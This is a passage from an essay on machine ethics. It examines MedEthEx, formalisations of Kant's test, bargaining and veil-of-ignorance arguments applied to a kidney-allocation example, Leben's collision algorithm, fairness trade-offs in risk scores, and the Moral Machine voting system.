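| Severe harm | Try again (guess) | Try again (follows) | Try again (follows) |

The answers marked "follows" can be deduced from a labelled case if we assume that a greater harm or a greater lost benefit never weakens the argument for trying again. Of the 14 cases that nobody had labelled, 12 follow, and in the other two the program went beyond what can be deduced. The cancer case involved both some harm and some lost benefit, but the program dropped the condition about benefit because a shorter rule fitted the labels just as well.

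These two guesses matter because Anderson and colleagues say that the rule supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help. In the table, some harm is enough reason to try again, while some lost benefit is not. But the answer for harm on its own is a guess. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, by Anderson and Anderson, reports that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 unlabelled cases, judged by what they take to be the consensus of bioethicists. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicists' judgements, and the program contributed by suggesting a rule that those judgements bore out.

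People had already stated much of this rule, although Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had and that it was only implicit in what ethicists thought. To explain their label for the antibiotic case, the team wrote that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, and this alone gives the answer in half of the 18 cases. They justified trying again in the facial surgery case on the grounds that so much improvement was at stake and the refusal was less than fully autonomous, which is almost exactly the last line of the rule. Ross had also already ranked avoiding harm above doing good.

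According to *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life*, Buchanan and Brock had worked on a related problem, distinguishing three kinds of standard for a patient's capacity to decide, one of which is about outcomes. This doesn't show that they had stated the same rule as MedEthEx, which starts with a patient who is already competent. The part of the rule most likely to be new is its threshold, which some harm is enough to meet but a lost benefit meets only if it is great.

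That line is only as reliable as the scores. In the virus case, the expert counted relief from symptoms as a benefit. If another expert scored the next such patient's symptoms as a harm, the doctor would have to try again under the same rule. The rule is also less reliable in situations unlike the cases it was derived from. Anderson and Anderson put it into EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medicine and contacts a supervisor about serious refusals. They treat contacting a supervisor as equivalent to trying again, but all four labelled cases were about asking, and a patient may mind being reported much more than being asked twice.

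MedEthEx cannot choose between the two kidney patients, because it compares two ways of treating one patient and leaves out justice. The team hoped to add justice later if bioethicists agreed enough about it. Anderson and Anderson think machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree about what is right. On that view, the hospital should set the priorities itself, at least for now.

### Kant's test and the wording of a policy

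Other researchers have tried starting from one very general premise instead of a list of duties. Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on maxims, the policies behind our actions, that we could will everyone to follow. If everyone who needed money borrowed it on a false promise to repay, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The test therefore rules out false promises without mentioning promises or any other particular action.

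Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways a machine might apply the test. The simplest is to deduce actions directly from facts and look for inconsistencies. A more flexible machine would use commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A third kind could fit each new maxim in with those it already has, much as people revise their beliefs.

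Under this last approach, the machine's answer could depend on the order in which it receives its maxims. "Give each kidney to whoever has waited longest" and "give each kidney to whoever will live longest" cannot both decide who gets the hospital's kidney, and the machine might keep whichever maxim somebody entered first and reject the other for contradicting it.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version of the test in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had used for Gewirth's argument. A maxim here consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Kant as ruling out a maxim if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim. Singh adds the assumption that if everyone lies about something, nobody will believe it. Isabelle can then prove that lying is wrong,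 because a liar needs someone to believe the lie. Joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

Singh also tried a famous objection to Kant, in which a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Kant's critics say that the test forbids you to lie to him. Korsgaard answers that the murderer is hiding his purpose and thinks you don't know who he is, so your maxim is really to lie to a liar, and that could still work if everyone did it. Singh's system also classifies the lie as permissible, but it does not reproduce Korsgaard's argument. According to a comment in the code, the proof does not use her assumptions about what people believe, because they were too weak to produce a prohibition.

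Singh's version passed all eight tests of faithfulness to Kantian philosophy, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Singh chose the tests and checked the system against them while building it.

The main difficulty is deciding what somebody's maxim is. Suppose a doctor exaggerates her patient's illness to move him up the kidney list. If her maxim is "when my patient needs a kidney, I will exaggerate his illness to get him one sooner", it fails the test, because if every doctor did this, hospitals would stop believing the records. But if she words it as "when my patient is 52, has no diabetes and was born in this town, I will exaggerate his illness to get him a kidney sooner", it passes, because hardly any doctor would ever be in those circumstances and hospitals would go on trusting the records. Singh gives a similar example,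 a maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe". It ought to fail, but only because a person's name is morally irrelevant, and the test doesn't tell us that.

Wording can also make a harmless act fail the test. Critics of Kant worry that a man's maxim of marrying a man, to spend his life with him, would fail because reproduction would stop if every man did the same. Singh reports that Kantians often answer by rewording the circumstances as "when I love a man", so that the maxim passes. The rewording seems right, but we choose it because we understand what marriage is for.

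Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent this kind of tailoring. The logic therefore has no separate place for conditions, such as the American rule's restriction to the longest-lasting kidneys. People can also still choose how to describe the act. In one of Olson's examples, a woman plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job. Her maxim fails, because if everyone did this, somebody would murder her and she wouldn't keep the job. But Olson concedes that it might pass if she described the act as destroying "a collection of cells". That description is also true, but the facts used to reject her maxim are about murder.

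Olson says that the logic needs no built-in moral intuitions, only enough factual background. But Kant's test is itself a moral premise, so Olson has not derived moral conclusions from facts alone. The proof that false promises are wrong also relies on an unrealistic factual assumption, that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. In reality, people lend money even though some borrowers lie. If the assumption were true, the borrower's own false promise would be enough to destroy all trust. The borrower's plan would then contradict itself before we imagine anyone else following it, so the proof doesn't need the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to extend the logic with words like "few" and "most".

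A language model could do some of the translating from ordinary situations into logic. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), for example, the long-superseded GPT-3.5-turbo translates moral principles and facts into the programming language Prolog. A separate solver then tries to prove that an action violates a moral principle. People supply rules for what counts as each kind of violation, and the language model generates the other facts.

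The solver can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. But if the model has described a murder as the destruction of some cells, the solver will reason correctly from a bad description. A better model might choose descriptions as well as a thoughtful person would. In that case, the model would make the moral judgement about what matters in the situation, and the solver would only check the reasoning that follows from it.

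### "Only logical consequences"

People can learn from a proof assistant like Isabelle even though it produces only the logical consequences of what they put in, because they often don't know the consequences of what they believe. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few basic laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Frege was shocked, though the contradiction had been in his laws all along. People who doubt that machines can contribute to ethics sometimes say that machines produce only such consequences, but this isn't quite true of MedEthEx, whose two guesses went beyond its labels.

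Moral premises can surprise us in the same way. Suppose the hospital's committee adopts two rules. If one patient has waited at least three years longer than another, the one who has waited longer goes first. If not, the one who will live longer goes first. Both rules seem reasonable, and together they give an answer for any two patients whose expected survival differs. Now three patients need the same kidney:

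| Patient | Years waited | Expected years of life with the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 16 |

B goes ahead of A, because their waiting times are only two years apart and B will live longer. C goes ahead of B for the same reason. But A goes ahead of C, because A has waited four years longer. Whichever patient the hospital picks, another should have gone first under its rules. A committee that compared patients two at a time might not notice this conflict for years, while a program could check every group of three on the waiting list in moments. The program would need no moral premise of its own to do this, and the committee would learn that it could not always follow both of its rules.

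Singh made a discovery of this kind while formalising Kant. The universal law test leads to a contradiction if we apply it to badly formed maxims, whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Informally, the trouble is that nobody could obey a ban on eating breakfast that applied only while they were eating it. Singh therefore had to limit the test to well-formed maxims, and had not found this restriction discussed in the philosophical literature. The change is small, since nobody lives by badly formed maxims, but the computer's result did require revising a moral premise.

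Revising a premise because of what it implies is one step in reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. Badger's students used a version of it when they reordered their principles after a hard case. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, say that the rule MedEthEx learned "gives credence" to Rawls's method. But MedEthEx uses only half of the method, because it revises its rule to fit the labels and never revises the labels. Rawls also lets a convincing principle change our judgement about a case.

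The missing half would matter most when the labels conflict. Suppose two refusals have identical scores, but ethicists say to accept one and challenge the other. No rule based on those scores can fit both answers. Anderson and Anderson say that the cases must then differ in some feature that nobody has recorded, or that the scale is too coarse. Sometimes they will be right. The scale gives the cancer patient's earlier death −1 for harm, and a preventable rash could get the same score. Or perhaps one patient has young children, and the ethicists are relying on a duty to dependents that isn't on the list. But the ethicists may have made a mistake about one of the cases. Adding another duty or another point on the scale after every conflict can make any set of judgements look consistent, including prejudiced ones.

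Logic doesn't determine which belief to give up. The hospital's committee could rank patients by survival alone, which would put C first, or by waiting time alone, which would put A first. It could also give points for both. With one point for each year waited and half a point for each expected year of life, all three patients would get 10 points, and the committee would have to decide whether to accept the tie or change the weights. A program can work out how each option would affect everyone on the waiting list, and the committee can then judge which results it finds hardest to accept.

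## Does the way a problem is set already fix the moral answer?

Suppose the hospital has to choose one of three policies for allocating its kidneys, and each policy would give three patients a different number of extra years of life:

| Policy | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 1 | 7.3 | 108 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 224 | 4 |
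| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 125 | 5 |

Policy A has the highest average, B has the highest product, and C is best by maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best. As with Wolfram's mean and median, the arithmetic doesn't show which rule to use.

Some philosophers have hoped to derive the moral rule from the problem itself. If we specify who the people are, what each of them wants and on what terms they must agree, there may be only one agreement that rational people would reach, and a machine could work it out. A sceptic will reply that we can specify the people and the terms in many ways, and that whoever picks the specification has already chosen the policy. Both could be right, since the answer may follow from the specification even if most of the moral choices were made in writing it.

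### Bargaining for an answer

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, treats justice as the result of an ideal bargain between people who each want as much as possible for themselves. They all start by claiming the most they could get, and then make concessions. A person's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up:

(claim − what they get) / (claim − what they would have without an agreement)

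Gauthier argues that rational people would choose the agreement in which the largest relative concession anyone makes is as small as possible. He calls this principle minimax relative concession.

Suppose the three patients must pick one of the policies outright, and will gain nothing if they can't agree. Patient 1 claims 12 years, patient 2 claims 9 and patient 3 claims 5. Under A, patient 3 gives up four of those five years, a concession of 80%. Under C, patient 1 gives up seven of 12 years, or 58%. Under B, the largest concession is patient 1's, at four of 12 years, or 33%. The patients should therefore agree on B. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, which is to maximise the product of everyone's gains, also leads to B.

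Now suppose that patient 1 has a relative willing to donate a kidney, so that she would gain seven years even without an agreement. She will refuse C, because it would give her only five. Without C, patient 3 can claim at most four years. Under A, patient 3 gives up three of those four years, or 75%. Under B, patient 1 gives up four of the five years she could gain by bargaining, or 80%. Gauthier's rule now favours A. So does Nash's, because the product of the gains is 5 × 9 × 1 = 45 under A and 1 × 7 × 4 = 28 under B. The relative's offer to patient 1 therefore leaves patient 3 with one year instead of four.

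Gauthier knew that the starting point matters, and he doesn't let people bargain from advantages they gained by force or coercion. That restriction is sensible, but there are other advantages, such as money, good health or a willing relative. Somebody has to decide before the bargaining begins which of these a patient may use, so the bargain itself can't settle it.

The American philosopher John Rawls had already raised this problem about an earlier bargaining theory by R. B. Braithwaite. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) retells Braithwaite's story of two musicians who have to divide up their playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them playing at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to make noise, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that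 if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the analysis would let him drum as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that we need a morally acceptable starting point before we can use a theory of bargaining to judge what is fair.

Researchers have also tried to settle moral questions by having programs play games against each other. The most famous of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each gets two years. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

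In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built moral programs that did better than amoral ones in a tournament of games like this. He promoted communication between players and let them test and copy each other's principles. An encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, points out that researchers in this early work hoped to get players to cooperate even if they met only once, which is impossible according to game theory, and that later researchers expected less from ethics.

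A principle that scores well in the tournament may still be a bad one. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, simulated similar games with two kinds of cooperator. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players who would otherwise refuse, and takes advantage of those who cooperate with everyone. It may well score higher for that reason, but a higher score wouldn't show that it is more moral than the conditional cooperator.

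Changing what the players are trying to achieve also changes the result. Suppose we reward a program for keeping the players' total prison time low, rather than just its own. If its partner stays silent, staying silent gives a total of four years and confessing gives ten. If its partner confesses, the total is ten either way, so silence is never the worse choice. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. It defines several moral rewards, some for good consequences and some for following norms, and compares how the agents behave over repeated games. Although the agents find their own strategies, people decided what to reward.

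### Rawls and "the desired solution"

Rawls wants to remove bargaining advantages altogether. He imagines people choosing the principles of justice for their society in what he calls the original position, behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents, generation or idea of a good life. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. Since they all have the same information and reason equally well, the same arguments will convince all of them. Rawls says we can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

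This looks like something that a computer could solve, and Rawls does describe the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. But he also says that a problem of rational choice has a definite answer only once we know the people's beliefs and interests, their alternatives and how they make up their minds. If we describe the situation differently, they will choose different principles. He thinks there are indefinitely many versions of the original position, and so indefinitely many "theorems of moral geometry". He is frank about how he picked his own:

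"We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution."

Rawls explains this remark in his next sentence, where he says that if people knew their own circumstances, arbitrary facts about them would bias the outcome. He wants an agreement that doesn't depend on luck or threats, although out of context the remark sounds like a confession that he rigged the result. He also gives separate reasons for each condition. Most people would accept, for example, that nobody should be able to tailor the principles to suit their own case.

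But Rawls does use the answers to check the set-up. If the principles people would choose conflicted with a firm conviction, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, he would consider changing the description of the original position. He would also consider giving up a conviction if the description seemed more reasonable. In this way he applies reflective equilibrium to the set-up itself. Rawls thinks a theory is justified when all its parts support each other, and doesn't claim to deduce justice from self-evident premises.

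An article in Revista IDEES objects that people often present Rawls's original position as if rational choice theory dictated its conclusion. A computer that worked out what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose would do a useful but small part of what Rawls did. He also had to decide what those people would know, and defend that decision to readers who could reject it.

### How likely are you to be patient 3?

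Even people who agree about the veil can disagree about what to choose behind it. Rawls argued that people would use maximin, which leads to C among the hospital's three policies. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks us to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society, and to choose whatever gives us the most utility on average. If each year of life counts equally, A gives an expected 12/3 + 9/3 + 1/3 ≈ 7.3 years, more than B or C.

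We can see how much depends on the probabilities by letting p be the chance of turning out to be patient 3, and splitting the remaining chance equally between the other two. The expected numbers of years are:

A: 10.5 − 9.5p
B: 7.5 − 3.5p
C: 5

A is best if p is below 1/2, B is best between 1/2 and 5/7, and C is best above 5/7. If the chances are equal, p is 1/3, so Harsanyi's method picks A. To prefer C on these grounds, people would have to think they were much more likely to be patient 3 than either of the other patients.

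Harsanyi's main objection to maximin is that people who follow it act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. He imagines someone in New York who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Under maximin, this person must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

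Harsanyi also tests maximin on a case much like the kidney one. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks that under maximin the drug would go to the second patient, because he is worse off, and that this is plainly wrong. Rawls has a partial defence, because he meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for a doctor with one dose. But Harsanyi also gives an example about a whole society, which under maximin would have to pay for a very slight improvement in one severely disabled person's condition, even if that meant denying many others a higher education.

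Rawls replies, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College (2021), that people in the original position have no objective grounds for thinking they have an equal chance of being anybody. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose I offer you $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, or $100 if she loses, and you must pick one. If you bet on her winning, you are treating her chance as at least a half, whether or not you thought about it.

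This shows that we can describe a choice as if it relied on probabilities, but not that the chances behind the veil should be equal. In a footnote, Harsanyi gives another justification for equal chances, which is that they may simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. That seems to me a much better argument, but it makes the equal chances a moral premise.

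Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly argues that Rawls's version of the veil expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the sum of everyone's utility, so the two were not disagreeing about a technical point of decision theory. The dispute continues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, which criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak for relying on a version of Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances.

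Accepting equal chances doesn't settle the matter, because Harsanyi averages utility, not years. Suppose the first few years matter most to people, so that going from one year to two is worth as much as going from six to 12. Utility then grows with the logarithm of the number of years. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the years, so Harsanyi's method now picks B, the policy with the highest product. Rawls objected that utilities of this kind reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how much importance people attach to things. Whoever is right, a programmer who enters years where Harsanyi meant utility could change which policy the method picks without noticing.

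### A rule for car crashes

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposed a version of maximin for self-driving cars that can't avoid hitting somebody. The car estimates each person's chance of surviving each action, then does what a self-interested person would agree to in the original position. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which a car with one passenger comes upon four pedestrians. It can slow down and hit them, or swerve into a wall:

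| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 99% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1.03 |

For each action, the car finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have, which is 5% if it slows down and 1% if it swerves. It takes the action with the higher figure, so it slows down and hits the pedestrians. If two actions tie, the car compares their next lowest figures, and if they remain tied to the end it picks one at random.

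Maximin allows almost three more expected deaths in order to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points. The choice would be the same with a hundred pedestrians in the road. If the 1% and the 5% were swapped, the car would swerve instead. Leben answers that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently, and that people who really didn't know which person they would be might prefer maximin.

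The second answer is hard to accept in this case. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved. A self-interested person would surely want it to swerve. Leben could say, as Rawls did, that people behind the veil can't assume equal chances. But he justifies comparing the next-lowest figures by saying that people have an equal chance of being the next person along. If they can assume equal chances there, it is unclear why they can't assume them from the start.

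Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the rule. He argues that a large enough benefit should be worth some very small risk of the worst outcome, a principle of rational choice that Harsanyi's Chicago example also relies on. He also questions whether Leben has applied Rawls correctly, because Rawls's parties divide up goods that everyone wants, such as liberty and income. Survival may be such a good, but a chance of survival is a gamble on getting it. The distinction matters because the rule looks much better when outcomes are certain. If every collision were certain to kill, each action would leave somebody dead, and the usual maximin tie-break would save the four pedestrians.

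Survival chances may be the wrong thing to put in the table, or at least not enough. Leben allows that designers could add each person's remaining years of life, which would favour the young. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if this puts others at risk, partly because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. On his view, it matters who is responsible for the danger, and Leben's table leaves that out. Keeling, in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends such simplified cases against four arguments that they are irrelevant to real cars. A simple case can show what follows from a given set of facts, as this one does, but somebody has to judge whether the missing facts matter.

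### Fairness conditions that conflict

People sometimes set a problem that has no solution. Suppose the hospital scores each patient's risk that a new kidney will fail within five years, and wants the scores to be fair to two groups of 100 patients. The scores turn out like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 lose the kidney | 20, of whom 16 lose it |
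| Patients with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 lose the kidney | 80, of whom 16 lose it |
| Share of the group who lose the kidney | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of those who lose it | 68% | 50% |
| Average score of those who keep it | 32% | 24% |

The scores are calibrated within each group. For example, exactly 80% of the patients in each group who score 80% lose the kidney. But among patients who keep the kidney, those in group 1 had higher risk scores on average than those in group 2. If patients with low scores get priority, a patient in group 1 whose transplant would succeed is more likely to miss out than one in group 2.

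Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that better scoring can't remove this conflict unless it becomes perfect. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, people with the bad outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. Let r be the share of a group who lose the kidney (the base rate), y the average score of those people, and x the average score of everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal r:

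(1 − r)x + ry = r

We can rearrange this as:

(1 − r)x = r(1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, we can divide to get r/(1 − r) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so r must be too. If y is 1, then x must be 0, and the scores predict every outcome perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

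Kleinberg and colleagues report that Alexandra Chouldechova and another team independently found a similar conflict for yes-or-no predictions. These proofs help to explain a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again. Critics found that it overestimated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, while defenders found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be correct, because the groups had different rearrest rates and the predictions were far from perfect.

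The theorem also applies to scores from a committee, so replacing the computer with one wouldn't remove the conflict. The hospital would still have to decide which condition to give up. A doctor who uses the scores may care most that 20% means the same thing for every patient, while a patient in group 1 may care more about being passed over for a transplant that would have worked. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a choice. Before the theorem could be applied, the hospital also had to choose which groups to compare and to count failure within five years instead of ten.

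### The Moral Machine

Researchers at MIT put some of these choices to the public in an online experiment called the Moral Machine. In each question, participants saw a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and chose which group should die. The groups differed in characteristics such as age, sex, number and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. According to *Do androids dream of being good people?*, the experiment collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other researchers later used the data to build a voting system.

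Respondents could not answer that a person's age or sex should make no difference. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think age is irrelevant and pick at random, while the other 20 want to save the young. On average, the young will win by 60 votes to 40. A reader might conclude that most people want cars to favour the young, even though only 20 of the 100 do.

In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested the effect of the forced choice by letting people answer that a car should treat the two groups equally. Most people chose this option when the groups differed in age, sex or social status. British workshops and surveys described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund also found broad support for protecting all road users equally.

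Forcing people to choose between two outcomes can still be useful, because it can reveal how they would break a tie. A car that can't avoid a collision will hit somebody, and "treat them equally" doesn't determine whom. It might pick at random, stay in its lane or save the larger number, and each of these treats people equally in some sense. Leben's rule and Harsanyi's average both ignore age and sex, yet they give different answers about the passenger and the four pedestrians. But before asking which way a characteristic should count, we need to ask whether it should count at all, and the Moral Machine skipped that step.

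The role that people imagine themselves in also affects their answers. *Do androids dream of being good people?* mentions an earlier study in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Someone who wanted to program cars according to public opinion would have to decide whom to ask, and whether to ask them as citizens or as customers. *Do androids dream of being good people?* points out that researchers who would exclude sadists from the survey are already relying on a moral standard that didn't come from the survey.

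### Could a machine set the problem?

The set-up doesn't always matter. Suppose policy D would give the three patients 4, 4 and 3 years. All of them would do better under C, so every rule considered so far rejects D. A computer could run a decision through thousands of set-ups and report which answers hold in all of them. With A, B and C, no answer does, but the hospital would learn what its moral disagreement is about, such as how likely people should imagine they are to be patient 3, or how much more the first years of life matter than later ones.

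Working out the answer can also change the problem people want to set. Many people had asked for scores both calibrated and balanced before anyone proved that scores usually can't be both. A program could find conflicts like this one, as it could find the conflict between the committee's two rules about waiting and survival.

*Do androids dream of being good people?* maintains that human reason goes further than this, because it includes the ability to identify which problems are worth solving. That is a good criticism of a system that only imitates people's answers to questions with two options, since it can never reply that both options are bad or that the question leaves something out. But this limit comes from the way the system was trained, and other machines needn't share it. A language model given the information about patient 1's willing relative could suggest transplanting the relative's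 kidney and keeping the hospital's for somebody else, which would replace the original problem with an easier one. Language models may not do this reliably, however, especially as their moral answers can change with the wording of a question.

Both people and machines need moral premises to judge whether a problem has been set up well. No step in Rawls's method obviously requires a human being, but a machine following it would have to start from some convictions, which it would probably get from what people have written.

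The greater danger may be that machines become too good at setting problems. If there are indefinitely many versions of the original position, a capable machine could probably find a respectable-looking one for almost any conclusion. An administrator who wanted policy A could ask for a fair procedure that leads to it and receive Harsanyi's equal chances, while one who wanted C could receive Rawls's veil. Either way, the patients would see a valid calculation from premises that sound impartial. The patients could ask the machine which changes to the set-up would lead to a different policy, and then ask the administrator to defend the version the hospital used.

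## Can a majority vote supply the moral premises?

A hospital whose staff can't agree on how to rank patients could ask the public and have the computer follow the answer. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system like this for self-driving cars, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Even ethicists disagree about which principles such a car should follow, so they used the opinions people gave in the Moral Machine experiment instead.

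### From 1.3 million people to one set of weights

The researchers began with 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome with 23 numbers that encode, for example, whether those involved are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, from female doctors to dogs.

Next, a program builds a model of each voter. It gives the voter a weight for every feature and adds up the weighted features to get a score for each outcome, much as Samuel's program scored positions in checkers. People don't always choose consistently, so the model also adds some random noise. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

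Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

Suppose the hospital did this with only two features. The younger patient has waited seven years longer, and the older one would live four years longer with the kidney. One voter's choices suggest a weight of 0.2 for each year of waiting and 0.1 for each year of life. The younger patient's score is then higher by 0.2 × 7 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.0, so this voter has an 84% chance of choosing her. Another voter has weights of 0.05 and 0.3, so the younger patient's score is lower by 0.85 and this voter has a 20% chance of choosing her.

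The program then averages all the voters' weights, which gives 0.125 and 0.2 for these two voters. It applies these averages to each new case. Here the younger patient leads narrowly, by 0.125 × 7 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.075, so she gets the kidney.

Formally, this last step is an election. The summary model implies what share of voters would rank the outcomes in each possible order, and a voting rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and his co-authors proved that the choice of rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner. So the car only has to multiply and add, which it can do in the split second before a crash. The result is this simple because the summary has already replaced 1.3 million different people with one set of weights and some noise.

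In 3,000 test cases with two outcomes each, the summary picked the same winner as an election among the individual voter models 98.2% of the time, and with ten outcomes it did so 95.1% of the time. These results show that averaging loses little information from the models, but not that the models match the real voters. Noothigattu and colleagues could not test that, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test cases. The individual models are probably rough, since the program had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from an average of about 14 choices. In a simulation with only ten features, models based on 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84% of the time. Many of the errors may cancel out across so many people, but the tests don't measure how many.

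The system is meant as a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it, but we still need some reason to do what it recommends. One possible reason is that majority approval makes an act right. Another is that majority approval is evidence that the act is right, as a crowd's guesses may be evidence of an animal's weight. A third is that a vote gives somebody the authority to act when people disagree, whether or not the majority is correct.

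### Does majority approval make an act right?

"Most voters would choose the younger patient" is a descriptive statement. To conclude that she ought to get the kidney, we also need the moral premise that we ought to do what most voters would choose. A vote can't establish that premise, because a majority in favour of majority rule would only persuade people who already accept majority rule.

In *Do androids dream of being good people?*, Génova, Moreno and González argue that researchers who run such surveys don't really believe the premise either. Suppose the people who answer the survey are prejudiced against women. Most researchers would say that the machine must not copy this prejudice, however many people share it. But to call it a prejudice rather than just another preference, they need a standard of fair treatment that didn't come from the survey. Leaving out sadists also requires a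 moral standard from outside the survey. So the researchers have some moral knowledge, or at least some moral beliefs, before they count the votes.

If a survey has too many young men, a statistician can correct this bias without judging anyone's opinions, by giving the young men's answers less weight until the sample matches the population. The correction still relies on the moral premise that everyone in the population should count equally, but many people would accept that premise. Reweighting does not correct a second kind of bias, a prejudice that most of the population shares.

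A defender of majority rule could refuse to make any moral corrections, since sadists are rare and the other voters will usually outvote them. This position is consistent, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) uses anti-Roma discrimination to show its ugly consequence. In some parts of Europe, most people hold anti-Roma views. If majority approval made acts right, discrimination against Roma people would be right in those places. A Roma person who objected would be morally mistaken, and so would anyone who tried to change the majority's mind, until they succeeded.

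The defender could say instead that an act is right if most people would approve of it after learning the facts and considering everyone's interests impartially. This view is more plausible and may well condemn the discrimination. But people's actual votes would then no longer be the standard, and, as with Rawls's original position, somebody would have to decide what counts as considering interests impartially.

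Noothigattu and his co-authors say that society's view can serve as an approximation when we don't have the true moral principles. They don't need to claim that majorities make acts right, but their argument does depend on whether votes are good evidence of what is right.

### Is the majority evidence of what is right?

In 1907, Francis Galton studied a contest to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average guess was very close to the true weight. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that morality has no single answer that anyone can verify in this way, so averaging moral judgements is a category error. This objection conflates whether a moral question has a right answer with whether anyone can verify it. A question could have a right answer that nobody can verify, and moral realists think that many moral questions have right answers. But if nobody can verify the answers, it is much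 harder to find out whether the crowd is any good at judging them.

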